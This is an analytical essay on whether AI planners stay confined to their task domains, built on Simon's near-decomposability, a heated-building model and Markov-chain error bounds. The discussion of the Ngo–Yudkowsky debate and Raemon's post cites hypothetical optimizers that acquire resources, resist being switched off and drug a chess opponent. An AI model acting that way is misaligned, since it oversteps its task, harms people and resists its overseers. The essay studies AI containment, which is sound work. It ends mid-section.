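# Weak coupling is not zero coupling: whether AI planners stay within their task domains

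## The argument that weakly coupled domains keep a planner inside them

A planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting and ranking their outcomes. A chess program that compares lines of play is a planner, and so is a controller that runs a building's heating by simulating tomorrow's temperatures. A planner's task domain is the set of variables its operators intend it to affect. The heating controller's domain is the temperature of certain rooms. The price of electricity, the tenants' opinion of the landlord and nearly everything else are outside it.

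Much of the worry about capable AI concerns planners whose effects spread beyond their domains. A common reassurance is that most tasks involve only a small part of the world, that this part has little to do with the rest, and that a planner built for the task will therefore stay within it. This is usually called confinement. A planner is confined if its effects outside its domain stay within a tolerance, which is the largest outside effect that the person claiming confinement is willing to accept. Confinement comes in degrees, and a planner can be confined even if it has some effect outside its domain.

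The reassurance borrows an idea about complex systems that is much older than the debate over AI.

### Simon's building

The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem solving. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within its parts are strong and the interactions between them are "weak, but not negligible".

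His example is a building whose outside walls insulate it perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that hardly insulate at all divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the temperature starts out uneven throughout the building. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ widely from each other. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

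Simon described the building with a table of coefficients, each giving the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. In his invented figures, neighbouring cubicles in the same room have a coefficient of 100, cubicles on either side of a room wall have 1 or 2, and cubicles with no common wall have none. Each coefficient is a coupling, which measures how fast one part of a system changes per unit of change in another, and is written ε when it is small. Weak coupling means that the influence between parts is small compared with the influence within them. Zero coupling is a far stronger condition because it rules out influence by any route, over any length of time.

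The table shows how easily weak coupling can be mistaken for zero coupling. Simon's building has three rooms, A, B and C. No cubicle in A touches a cubicle in C, so every entry for that pair is blank. But A and C are still coupled through B. Heat flows from A into B and from B into C, which is why the whole building ends up at one temperature.

In the short run, each part of such a system behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow temperatures across the building. Simon and the economist Albert Ando had proved both propositions for a class of mathematical models.

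Simon's building has no heater. Put one in room A, and let a planner run it with the task of keeping A at 21 degrees. Room A is now the task domain and room B is the outside. Leave room C out, give A and B the same heat capacity, and let each room settle quickly to a single temperature. Then two equations describe the building:

dT_A/dt = h − ε(T_A − T_B)

dT_B/dt = ε(T_A − T_B)

Here T_A and T_B are the room temperatures in degrees, h is the rate in degrees per hour at which the heater alone would warm A, and ε has the unit "per hour". If ε is 0.01 per hour and A is ten degrees warmer than B, B warms by a tenth of a degree in an hour. The wall is a "link", meaning a route by which actions inside the domain affect variables outside it, or the reverse.

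### The argument in steps

The following premises reconstruct the reassuring argument from claims made in different parts of the debate over narrow AI. Nobody discussed below asserts all of them.

1. Complex systems divide into parts that are only weakly coupled to one another.
2. A planner's task falls within one of those parts.
3. What happens in one weakly coupled part does not affect the others.
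4. Therefore a planner for that task has no effect outside its domain, or has no reason to have one.

Simon's essay supports the premise about weakly coupled parts with examples from chemistry and offices. A typical covalent bond, which holds a molecule together, has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another. In a firm, people in the same department deal with each other more than with people elsewhere. Simon also explained why such structure should be common: the complex things that have time to form are those made of stable sub-assemblies. He illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts. One builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, while the other has to start a watch again whenever the telephone interrupts him. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part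 added, the second man needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon went on to propose the "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things.

Simon listed some exceptions himself. Consumers form a part of the economy that has strong links to most of the other parts. Telephone wires and nerve cells carry strong, specific interactions over long distances, so distant parts are not always weakly coupled. Simon also left open how far the world looks hierarchic because people fail to notice the systems that are not. The empty world hypothesis is that someone who wants a tolerable description of reality can ignore most of the possible interactions. Simon did not address whether a planner searching for a high score can ignore them too.

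The premise that a task falls within one part is weaker than it looks, because people name tasks by their goals and not by everything needed to achieve them. "Keep room A at 21 degrees" mentions only room A, but doing it takes electricity, a working heater and a tenant who leaves the thermostat alone, all of which involve things outside the room. Some tasks do fit within one part. Placing the others in a single part assumes much of what the argument is meant to establish.

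The main problem is the third step, which treats weak coupling as no coupling. People seldom state this step, and it contradicts the definition it depends on, since parts whose interactions are weak but not negligible do affect each other. In the building, the step means setting ε to zero in the equation for room B. That is an excellent approximation for many purposes. An engineer who wants to know how fast room A warms up this morning can drop the term with little loss of accuracy. But the approximation is good for that question over that morning, and the argument applies it to every plan the controller might make and to every length of time.

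### Cannot, and has no reason to

The conclusion joins two claims with an "or", and they need different support.

One is that the planner is unable to affect the outside by more than the tolerance. This follows from weak coupling only with the added premise that no action open to the planner sends a large effect through any link. Whether that premise holds depends on the planner's leverage, meaning how large an effect it can send through a link given ε, its range of action, its resources, its time and any amplification along the way. For example, an industrial furnace can send more heat through the same wall than a small heater can.

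The other claim is about incentive. A planner has an incentive to affect the outside if some plan that does so ranks above every plan that leaves the outside alone. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, that outside changes never raise the planner's score by more than making them lowers it. This doesn't follow from the score mentioning only variables inside the domain. The controller's score depends on T_A alone, yet T_B appears in the equation for T_A, because a cold room next door draws heat out of room A. If the controller could also switch on a cheap heater in B, that might well improve its score. The controller would gain nothing by warming B only if B's temperature had no influence on A's.

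A planner can have either the ability or the incentive to affect another domain without having both. It may be better off with a warm room B and have no means of warming it. Or it may have no use for a warm room B and warm it anyway by running the heater in A, because heat goes through the wall whatever the controller is scored on. The second case matters more for the argument, since it means that a lack of incentive is not enough to establish confinement. One must also show that the planner's side effects stay within the tolerance.

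If ε is above zero, some influence crosses the domain boundary. This does not show that the planner can exert more influence across it than the tolerance allows, or that a plan to do so would score well.

### Where the pieces appear

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether an AI could do very hard intellectual work without becoming dangerous. Ngo found it plausible that a system trained only to prove theorems could far surpass human mathematicians and still have no goals about outcomes in the world. He based this claim about incentive on how the system would be trained, not on how weakly mathematics is coupled to anything else. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its programmers call the problem it is solving, which in the terms used above means that the coupling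 is never zero.

Yudkowsky's main objection concerned coupling between skills inside the planner. He compared a narrow AI to a system that drives only red cars. It may never drive a blue one, but the skill is the same, and by default the first red-car driver that training finds will be able to drive blue cars too. A task could be well isolated from the rest of the world and still require skills that are useful almost anywhere, and an argument from the structure of the world does not rule this out. Yudkowsky did think some narrow tasks were riskier than others. He allowed that a system using shallow memorised patterns and a great deal of search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, and he thought that science done purely on data the AI had no part in producing might be less dangerous than science in which it acts.

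The closest thing to the third step of the reconstruction appeared a few months later in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022). Raemon used an imagined AI that only writes plans to try to explain what Yudkowsky had meant. If this AI were asked for a way to cure cancer, most of the plans likely to work would involve acquiring resources. This bears directly on incentive, because resources usually lie outside the task domain and help with the goal inside it.

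Ngo answered in the comments by replacing curing cancer with nine tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. He wrote that the argument clearly failed for chess and that he was willing to concede it for the galaxy, which left open where and why it begins to hold. A commenter called DaemonicSigil guessed that whether an AI can do a task safely depends mostly on the task's difficulty and "how isolated it is from the real world". One of Ngo's tasks was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. DaemonicSigil thought it was hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Another commenter on Raemon's post, FireStormOOO, wrote that chess and the Riemann hypothesis are "not entangled with the physical world at all".

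That is correct of mathematics itself, since nothing anyone does in the physical world will change whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. But the work of looking for a proof is coupled to the world, because the machine doing it runs on physical hardware, draws power and prints results that people read and act on. Ruby, a third commenter, gave a lurid example in which a powerful enough optimizer, rewarded only for beating the grandmaster, might gather more computing power, protect its servers against being switched off and drug its opponent. Ngo replied that this was beside his point, since he was asking what some AI that people can actually build could do safely. Both can be right. Ruby's example shows that the task itself does not keep a planner inside its domain, and Ngo's reply is compatible with something else keeping it there, such as the narrow space of moves that programmers give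 a chess engine.

DaemonicSigil's proposal is more careful than FireStormOOO's, because "how isolated" allows for degrees. Ngo asked why danger should begin at one level of difficulty and entanglement with the world rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil answered that nobody knows the exact threshold. Ngo based his own hope on how humans evolved. In the discussion of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he said that evolution pushed humans very hard towards pursuing goals in the world, so he would be surprised if machines could not beat people at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic. This argument, too, depends on the planner's history, so it could succeed even for a task with strong links to everything.

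A reply in the discussion of *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* questions the premise that a task falls within one domain. It grants that an AI that optimizes only within a narrow, siloed domain may be safe, as a chess program is. But it argues that a science-capable AI is hard to confine in this way, because science is usually a task in the real world.

Under the proposal called Bounded AI, developers would build systems that are very capable in one domain but deliberately weak in the abilities that would let them do large damage beyond it, and would keep the means to interrupt them. Its supporters cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an existing example. They ask for a boundary that keeps effects inside the domain from spreading out of it, which they say may exist by default or may need to be built. They exclude domains that people understand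 too poorly to bound the effects, including the automation of AI safety research. The proposal therefore makes confinement a requirement that each system has to meet in its domain, rather than inferring it from weak coupling, and it limits the planner as well as the domain.

### The best version

With those repairs made, the argument no longer needs "none" anywhere, and it becomes valid:

1. The domain's links to the outside are weak, with a coupling of at most ε.
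2. The planner acts only on variables inside the domain.
3. Given its leverage, the most that the planner can send through all of those links together, over the period in question, is smaller than the tolerance.
4. Therefore its effects outside the domain stay within the tolerance over that period.

This version concludes only that confinement is approximate, and it concerns what the planner is able to do. A version about what the planner has an incentive to do would replace the third premise with two others: that the planner never gains on balance from using a link, and that the side effects of its ordinary work stay within the tolerance.

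The argument now depends almost entirely on the third premise, which we can check in the building. Suppose the heater can never make room A more than D degrees warmer than room B. Then B warms by at most ε × D degrees per hour, and by at most ε × D × t degrees in t hours. With ε at 0.01 per hour and D at ten degrees, that is a tenth of a degree per hour. If half a degree of warming in room B is acceptable, the wall is sufficient protection for five hours, whatever the controller does with its heater and whatever its score rewards. After five hours, or sooner with a stronger heater, the bound no longer guarantees that the warming stays within half a degree.

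## Why an objective boundary may still fail to confine

The calculation of how far room B can warm did not depend on whether the wall is a real feature of the building or a line in somebody's description of it. Similarly, whether a task domain's edges are real or exist only in an observer's model does not determine whether they hold a planner in.

A boundary is objective if it exists in the world and not only in somebody's model of the world. Whether it confines a planner also depends on the planner, the tolerance and the period, so changing any of these may change the answer even if the boundary stays the same.

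### A test for objectivity

In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1994) proposed a test of whether something is real that doesn't require a theory of ultimate reality. He calls a thing "robust" if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. If three methods each have a one in five chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 125. The test doesn't give certainty, and Wimsatt doesn't claim that it does. He thinks scientists already use it to tell real results from artefacts of their instruments.

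One of his examples is the mesosome, which biologists once took for a new kind of structure inside bacteria. It appeared under a variety of laboratory treatments, which seemed to be evidence that it was real. But its size and number varied with the method of preparation in ways that made no sense for a real part of a cell. By the mid-1980s researchers largely knew how to produce or avoid mesosomes, and they had strong evidence that the preparation was folding the cell membrane into those shapes.

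The wall between the rooms passes the test easily. A visitor can touch it, find it on the builder's drawings, or infer it from temperatures that are uniform within each room but differ between the two. An engineer can use a sensor on the wall's surface to measure its conductance, the rate at which it lets heat through per degree of temperature difference, and can check the result against how fast room B warms. Suppose both methods give 10 watts per degree, and warming room B by one degree takes 1,000 watt-hours. Dividing 10 by 1,000 gives ε, which is 0.01 per hour. Anyone with working instruments will get the same number, which shows that the boundary is objective, but the number is above zero, so the wall still leaks heat.

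### Four cases

When room A is ten degrees warmer than room B, the heating controller stays within the half-degree tolerance over five hours, so the objective boundary confines it in this case.

Now suppose room A is a kiln for drying timber. The planner's task is to hold it at 60 degrees, and room B starts at 20. Room B warms by about 0.4 degrees per hour and passes the tolerance after 75 minutes. The wall has the same conductance and is as objective a boundary as before, but it does not confine this planner.

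A planner can stay confined even when the boundary depends on observers. Suppose two neighbours' lawns meet without a fence. The line between the plots is recorded only in the land register, so a botanist who had never seen the register could not find it. A robot mower plans its routes over the left-hand plot. Its power cable is ten metres long and the socket is twelve metres from the line, so the mower never reaches the other plot, and the neighbour doesn't mind a few stray clippings. The mower's effects therefore stay within the tolerance, although the boundary is a convention. The cable confines the mower and the line plays no part, but confinement concerns only where the effects end up.

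Suppose the mower has a thirty-metre cable and its score depends on how quickly it finishes the left-hand plot. The line is the same convention as before, but it no longer confines the mower, because the fastest routes have wide turns that take it half a metre into the neighbour's grass, cutting as it goes, at the end of each pass.

The two room cases differ in the planner's leverage. On the lawn, the difference is leverage together with a score that makes crossing the line worthwhile. So even after showing whether a domain is objective or a convention, we still have to work out what the planner can send across its boundary and whether it would gain by crossing.

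Some boundaries are hard to place on either side of this division. Managers invent a firm's departments, but once the staff work according to them, an outsider could identify the departments by counting who talks to whom. Simon thought departmental boundaries play much the same role as the walls in his building. He also remarked that a firm's formal hierarchy exists only on paper, and that its people have many dealings outside the lines of authority. A planner that schedules one department's work may therefore have a measurable boundary around it and still affect other departments through dealings that aren't on the organization chart.

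### What is relative even when the physics is not

The conductance of the wall doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. But anyone who calls room A a "part" of the building has to decide which variables to follow, over what time scale, and how small an influence must be to count as negligible.

The choice of variables matters because a wall that holds back heat may do little to stop a radio signal, and the rooms on either side may share an electrical circuit. Yang (2025) writes in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* that a complex system often has several types of interaction, and so several network models, but an analyst needs only the model relevant to the problem. Simon's rooms A and C have no common wall, but wiring could still connect them directly. Operators who define a planner's domain by heat flow have not yet checked for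 such electrical connections.

Wimsatt had worked on this kind of relativity since the early 1970s. In *Complexity and Organization* (1974), he tried to explain Simon's remark that someone who believes in principle that parts explain wholes may have to study the whole in practice. As he summarised his analysis in a later paper, several partial descriptions, which he calls perspectives, apply to the same organism, and each divides it into different parts. Biologists then have to trace causes from variables in one perspective to variables in another. An anatomist, for example, treats the pancreas and the liver as two organs, but someone who studies blood sugar has to treat them together.

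Wimsatt used the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, one can specify each part completely by studying it in isolation. The parts of an evolved system have developed together and may be hard to identify. Wimsatt also describes networks so richly connected that no division into levels or perspectives seems to capture their organisation. He calls them "causal thickets" and thinks that much of psychology and the social sciences deals with them. A task set in a causal thicket may have no objective boundary, but its planner may still be confined. For example, a program that chooses the hour of a weekly meeting works among an office's many closely connected activities, but it can do little to affect them beyond moving the meeting.

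A division into parts can also fail when somebody rearranges the parts. Wimsatt gives the example of several amplifiers connected in a row. The total amplification is the product of the individual ones, so their order makes no difference. If some of the same amplifiers are connected in parallel, swapping two of them can change the total, so the independence from order holds only for one kind of arrangement. A planner may be able to choose the arrangement. For example, if operators measure the coupling between two rooms with the door shut, their measurement may not hold once a planner that controls the door opens it.

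Whether two systems count as separate also depends on the time scale, even when the variables stay fixed. With the heater off, the temperature difference between the two rooms halves about every 35 hours, and after a week less than four per cent of it is left. Someone who reads the thermometers every hour will describe two rooms at different temperatures, while someone who reads them once a month will describe one building at one temperature, and both descriptions are accurate. Confinement depends on the period over which the tolerance applies, which may be far longer than the period over which anyone checked that the rooms were separate.

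The cut-off is the most obviously chosen of the three. In Simon's chemical example, a cut-off slightly below the strength of a covalent bond divides a substance into its molecules. A cut-off below the strength of a hydrogen bond would merge hydrogen-bonded molecules into larger parts. If a substance has no bonds of intermediate strength, any cut-off in the wide gap between the two gives the same molecules, which is a good reason to regard them as objective. Where strengths vary without a gap, moving the cut-off moves the boundaries. Yang observes that analysts usually decide where one order of strength ends and the next begins by using their knowledge of the discipline and the accuracy they need, not mathematics.

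How much accuracy people need depends on what they want to know. The philosophers Bechtel and Richardson give an example from astronomy in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*. Someone who wants to predict a planet's orbit can treat most of the influence of the other planets as a minor disturbance. The same influence matters more to someone who wants to know how variations in the orbit affect the climate.

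A cut-off is therefore different from a tolerance, although both mark what somebody is prepared to ignore. The cut-off applies to the strength of a coupling, and an analyst chooses it to make a description accurate enough. The tolerance applies to the total effect on the outside and depends on what people there can put up with. For example, the owner of a wine collection in room B may have good reason to worry about a wall, even though an engineer is right to neglect it.

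Ranking couplings by strength also doesn't show which will matter. Simon points out that electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, but gravity matters far more at the scale of planets and stars. Positive and negative charges balance within small pieces of matter, so large bodies have little net charge, while their gravity adds up. An analyst who looked only at atoms and discarded gravity as the weakest force would be unable to explain why planets stay in orbit.

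### A planner with a better model

There is good reason to think that the objectivity of a boundary matters to safety, and part of it comes from Simon. He suspected that people overlook systems without a hierarchic structure, since following all their interactions would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. He thought the opposite explanation, that people understand the world because it really is hierarchic, was "at least half the truth". If the other half is that some boundaries reflect our own limits, a planner with more memory and better models might find and use links that we have averaged away.

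Bechtel and Richardson's account of problem-solving strengthens this worry. People have limited memory, attention and patience, so they narrow a search by assuming in advance what a solution will look like. Their mistakes are therefore systematic, because a method fails in exactly the cases that don't meet its assumptions. Bechtel and Richardson add that other organisms might make different assumptions, but that none could handle complex problems without making some. A planner would then have its own blind spots, and we have no reason to expect them to match ours.

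Scientists have built models whose simplifying assumptions ruled out the influence they were studying. Biologists long disputed whether natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Wimsatt found that models of the process, which started from genes and individual organisms, contained an assumption equivalent to saying that groups did not exist, so they gave group selection no significant effect. Removing the assumption lets researchers investigate how large the effect is, but does not by itself show its size.

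A planner's discovery of a link leaves the same question open. Simon's table of heat flows contains more detail than one thermometer per room can show. The first cubicle in room A touches only one of the two cubicles in room B. A planner that modelled every cubicle could therefore aim heat at that one, a plan that can't be stated in terms of room temperatures. But the targeted cubicle exchanges heat with its neighbour in B fifty times as readily as it receives heat from A. Even if the planner kept its own cubicle in A ten degrees warmer than everything else, the targeted cubicle would be only about a tenth of a degree warmer than its neighbour, so the link is real but of very little use.

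Some overlooked links may be strong, such as an air duct that nobody put on the plans. A better model can also remove links, just as biologists dropped the mesosome from their model of the bacterial cell when they had better evidence. Knowing more about the building would not increase the wall's conductance, though it might lead the planner to a door. So the limits of human modelling affect which links a planner can find, but they don't settle how much it can send through them.

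Links missing from the list affect how far people should trust a claim of confinement, because the repaired argument adds up what the planner can send through all the links, and leaving one out makes the total too low. Some bounds avoid this problem because they need no list. For example, a 100-watt heater cannot itself supply enough heat, by any route, to warm room B by more than a tenth of a degree per hour. However, that bound covers only the heater's own heat, and it would fail if the controller found a way to switch on a boiler elsewhere in the building.

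Where people do have to rely on a list, Wimsatt's test suggests looking for links by several methods that are genuinely independent. Wimsatt notes that test designers chose questions for newer intelligence tests partly for their agreement with older tests, so the later agreement between the tests was weak evidence that either was valid. Similarly, two inspectors who work from the same floor plan will both miss a duct it omits, but a third who releases smoke in room A and watches for it in room B may find it.

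## What the theorems on nearly decomposable systems guarantee

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like two simpler systems laid on top of each other. One is a set of parts that don't interact, and the other is an aggregate system with a single variable for each part. Mathematicians now call this the Simon–Ando theorem. Simon's two propositions about the short run and the long run are based on it, and Ando and Simon wrote that it justifies economists in ignoring weak links when they study one market at a time.

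Anyone using the theorem to show that a planner stays in its domain needs to know which approximations the theorem permits, over what period, and for what kind of system.

### The two phases

The theorem is about systems whose next state is a fixed linear function of their present state. If x(t) lists the values of all the variables at step t, then x(t+1) = A x(t), where A is a matrix, a table of numbers giving the effect of each variable on each of the others. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, write the matrix of a nearly decomposable system as

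A = A* + εC

The matrix A* has nonzero entries only in square blocks along its diagonal, one block for each part, so it describes the system with every link between parts cut. The matrix C contains these links, and the small number ε sets their strength.

A reduced version of Simon's building has two rooms with two cubicles each. Every hour, each cubicle's temperature moves 30 per cent of the way towards that of the other cubicle in its room, and 0.1 per cent of the way towards that of the cubicle directly across the wall. So ε is 0.001 per hour, and the two matrices are:

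```
       0.7  0.3   0    0              -1   0   1   0
A*  =  0.3  0.7   0    0       C  =    0  -1   0   1
        0    0   0.7  0.3              1   0  -1   0
        0    0   0.3  0.7              0   1   0  -1
```

Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 24 and 20 degrees, and those in room B at 12 and 8. After five hours, the temperatures in A are 21.96 and 21.92, and those in B are 10.08 and 10.04. A model that left out the wall's leak would put the cubicles in A at 22.02 and 21.98, an error of 0.06 degrees. After 1,000 hours, both cubicles in A are at 16.8 degrees and both in B are at 15.2. The model without the leak still puts the rooms at 22 and 10, an error of more than five degrees.

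The two phases occur because temperature differences die away at different speeds. Each hour, a difference between cubicles in the same room shrinks to about 0.4 of its size, while the difference between the two rooms shrinks only to 0.998 of its size. These factors are eigenvalues of A, the numbers by which certain patterns of temperature are multiplied at each step. The differences within rooms almost disappear before the difference between rooms visibly changes. *On Mixed-Precision Iterative Methods and Analysis for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Processes* (Kalantzis, Squillante and Wu, 2025) sets the same conditions in general form. The fast eigenvalues stay well away from one however small ε is, while the slow ones differ from one by an amount proportional to ε. The slow phase therefore lasts on the order of 1/ε steps, so a wall that insulates ten times better makes it ten times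 longer.

*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the phases using successive powers of a matrix, for a system that moves at random among states in two groups. Within each diagonal block, the rows soon become nearly identical. By then, where the system started within a group no longer affects where in that group it is likely to be. Much later, the rows of the whole matrix become identical, and the starting group no longer matters either.

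Shpak and colleagues mark the stages with times that depend on how much error one accepts. In the small building, the cubicles in each room are within a tenth of a degree of each other by the fifth hour. Until about the 43rd hour, each room's average stays within half a degree of what it would be if the wall insulated perfectly. The two rooms come within a tenth of a degree of each other after about 2,400 hours, or 100 days.

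Shpak and colleagues also point out that two simplifications are valid at different times. In the first few hours, an analyst may treat the rooms as separate but needs more than one thermometer per room, because the cubicles still differ in temperature. Between the fifth hour and the 43rd, both simplifications work. After that, one thermometer per room is still enough, but the rooms can no longer be treated as separate. The long-run half of the theorem therefore allows an analyst to replace many variables with a few, as long as the links among those few are kept.

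Outside this example, "one thermometer per room" needs some care. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, explain that a single index can represent all the variables within a part because they come to move in proportion to each other, though they don't have to become equal. If one cubicle always settles two degrees above its neighbour, the cubicle across the wall from the warmer one receives heat according to that higher temperature, not the room's average.

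A system that seems to divide into distinct parts may still lack these phases. Shpak and colleagues looked for them in models of evolution, where the parts are clusters of genotypes around local fitness peaks. Many of these models have the two phases if offspring differ from their parents only by point mutations and the mutation rate is low enough. The condition for having them appears difficult to satisfy when parents' genes recombine.

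### How a passive leak adds up

Once the cubicles have settled, the building reduces to the two rooms of the earlier equations. With the heater off and no heat lost outdoors, subtracting one equation from the other shows how the gap between the rooms, G = T_A − T_B, changes:

dG/dt = −2εG, so G(t) = G(0) × exp(−2εt)

The factor of two arises because room A cools while room B warms. With ε at 0.001 per hour, about 2 per cent of the gap closes in 10 hours and about 86 per cent in 1,000 hours. The wall is the same in both cases, and no one is pushing heat through it.

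The following table gives the share of the gap that has closed for several strengths of coupling.

| Coupling ε (per hour) | After 10 hours | After 1,000 hours | After 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Down each column, where time is fixed, the effect approaches zero as the coupling does. Along each row, as time passes, it approaches 100 per cent for every coupling except zero. For every nonzero ε, the two rooms end up at the average of their starting temperatures, and ε determines only how long they take to get there. Zero coupling is therefore a good guide to what a very weak coupling does by a fixed date, but not to where the system ends up.

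This leak can only even out an existing temperature difference, so room B never becomes warmer than the average of the two starting temperatures. If the owner of room B can accept that average, the leak stays within the tolerance whatever the wall's conductance.

### What "sufficiently weak" means

Summaries of the theorem tend to say that if the links are sufficiently weak, the parts behave almost independently for a while. Fisher and Ando explain in a footnote that what counts as sufficiently weak depends on the standard of approximation one wants. The stricter the standard, the weaker the links have to be. The theorem guarantees that for any standard short of exactness, some nonzero strength of coupling is weak enough.

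In symbols, with δ for the largest acceptable error, the guarantee is:

for every δ > 0 there is an ε* > 0 such that every coupling below ε* keeps the error below δ.

One chooses δ first, and ε* depends on that choice. No nonzero coupling keeps the error below every δ.

In the two-room example, ε* falls as the requirement gets stricter. If no more than 2 per cent of the gap may close in 1,000 hours, the equation for G requires a coupling below about 0.00001 per hour, a hundred times weaker than that of the wall in the example. If the limit is 0.02 per cent, the coupling must be a hundred times weaker again. The builder can meet either requirement with a good enough wall. But a wall that only just meets the first requirement fails the second, and any wall that leaks at all fails some stricter requirement. A requirement that nothing should cross would need a coupling of exactly zero, and Fisher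 and Ando expressly exclude exact standards.

To apply the theorem, one must first settle the tolerance and the period, and then check whether the domain's coupling is weak enough for them. It may well be, but the reassuring argument usually gets these steps in the wrong order. It starts with a domain whose coupling is already fixed and moves from weak coupling straight to the conclusion that the approximation holds.

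Fisher and Ando wrote for social scientists, who face the same problem when they study one country's economy with little regard for the rest of the world, or a small group with little regard for its members' other roles. They also present a related theorem for systems where influence between parts is strong in one direction and weak in the other. In one example, the countries in an arms race respond to the weapons held by countries in other races but have little influence on those countries in return. Many task domains are lopsided in this way. A program that sets a shop's opening hours by the weather forecast depends heavily on the weather and has no noticeable effect on it. Confinement concerns only outgoing influence, so strong incoming influence doesn't by itself count against it.

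### How large the error is

A guarantee that some ε* exists is of limited use to someone with a particular wall. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (1975), the computer scientist Pierre-Jacques Courtois worked out what determines the size of the error. The systems are Markov chains, which move at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. The states fall into groups, and the chain seldom jumps between groups. Here ε is the maximum degree of coupling between groups, measured in probability per step.

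Courtois found that the accuracy of the Simon–Ando approximation depends on ε, on the groups' conditioning (how sharply their characteristic patterns respond to small changes in the numbers), and on their indecomposability (how firmly each group holds together). He also derived a way to compute estimates to order ε² from the characteristics of the groups. *Near complete decomposability* (1997), a later article on the same approximation, gives the error as O(ε). For small enough ε, the error is therefore at most some constant K times ε, so halving the coupling halves the bound.

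K depends on the properties of the groups and can be large. Suppose the partitions inside the rooms insulate much better than before, so that each cubicle moves only 0.3 per cent of the way towards its neighbour's temperature every hour instead of 30 per cent. The wall between the rooms hasn't changed, so ε is still 0.001 per hour. After 300 hours, a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room is still 16 per cent of its original size, while the difference between the rooms has already fallen to 55 per cent. The rooms no longer settle internally before they affect each other. A numerically small coupling between groups may therefore be too strong for the approximation if the coupling within each group is also weak.

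Courtois's method first analyses each group as if it were alone, then combines the groups using the probabilities of jumping between them. Its long-run error is small because it keeps the weak links in this summarised form. The same guarantee doesn't cover a model that leaves the links out. Such a model can't be used to calculate how much time the chain will eventually spend in each group, since without the links the chain would stay forever in the group where it started.

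Over a limited period, by contrast, the bound on the error grows with each step. Sonnentag (2025), in *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain*, gives a bound under which the error after each step is at most the previous error plus an amount that depends on how badly the simplified model matches the full one. If that amount is 0.001 per step, the bound reaches 1 after 1,000 steps. Two sets of probabilities can't differ by more than 2 on the measure he uses, so after 2,000 steps the bound rules out nothing. According to *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024), bounds of this kind are tight in general for the state of a chain after a given number of steps, meaning that some chains reach them, but they are not tight for its long-run behaviour. A small mismatch may therefore build up as the bound allows, although in many systems it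 won't.

Another weakness of long-run predictions is that they depend on knowing the weak links accurately. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, notes that people often can't determine the probabilities in such systems with high accuracy, and concludes that the long-run behaviour is quite sensitive to errors in them. Suppose a chain has two groups of states, A and B, and leaves either group with a probability of 0.001 per step. In the long run it spends half its time in each. If the probability of leaving A is really 0.002, an error of only 0.001, the chain spends a third of its time in A instead of half.

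Stewart adds that the resulting changes are not arbitrary, and Barlow's *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods* argues that such chains are usually well behaved if one considers only errors with a suitable structure. In the two-group chain, a one per cent error in the small probability, from 0.001 to 0.00101, moves the share of time in A only from 50 per cent to about 49.75. A long-run forecast therefore needs an estimate of the weak link that is accurate relative to the link's own size. An inspector who reports that a coupling is "zero, give or take 0.001" has measured it well enough to forecast the next few steps, but far too imprecisely to forecast the long run.

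### A miswired air conditioner

All the leaks so far have been passive, with heat flowing from the warmer side to the colder one, but a building may also contain devices that move heat the other way. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (Bousquet and Slotine, 2015) studies what happens to near-decomposability in such a case. Its method also applies to nonlinear systems, in which doubling a temperature difference need not double the flow of heat. Fisher and Ando had said their theorems were strictly known to hold only for linear relations, although Fisher had by then extended the main results to one class of nonlinear systems.

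Bousquet and Slotine's building has two storeys with two rooms each and loses no heat to the outside. Heat passes easily between rooms on the same storey and weakly between storeys. Their ε is a pure number, which in the example below is the conductance between storeys divided by the conductance within a storey. They assume that each part is "contracting", meaning that two copies of it started in different states approach each other exponentially. They derive a critical coupling, ε_c, below which the whole provably behaves approximately as the sum of its parts.

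Leaving out factors that equal one in their example, the critical coupling is

ε_c = β_f / (a + b × c / β_g)

The rate β_f measures how quickly the rooms on one storey settle, and β_g measures how quickly the storeys would settle with each other if ε did not slow them down. The numbers a, b and c limit how strongly the differences within storeys and the difference between storeys disturb each other. If ε < ε_c, a disturbance that passes from one kind of difference to the other and back returns smaller than it began. The threshold ε_c is higher when settling is faster and lower when this feedback is stronger.

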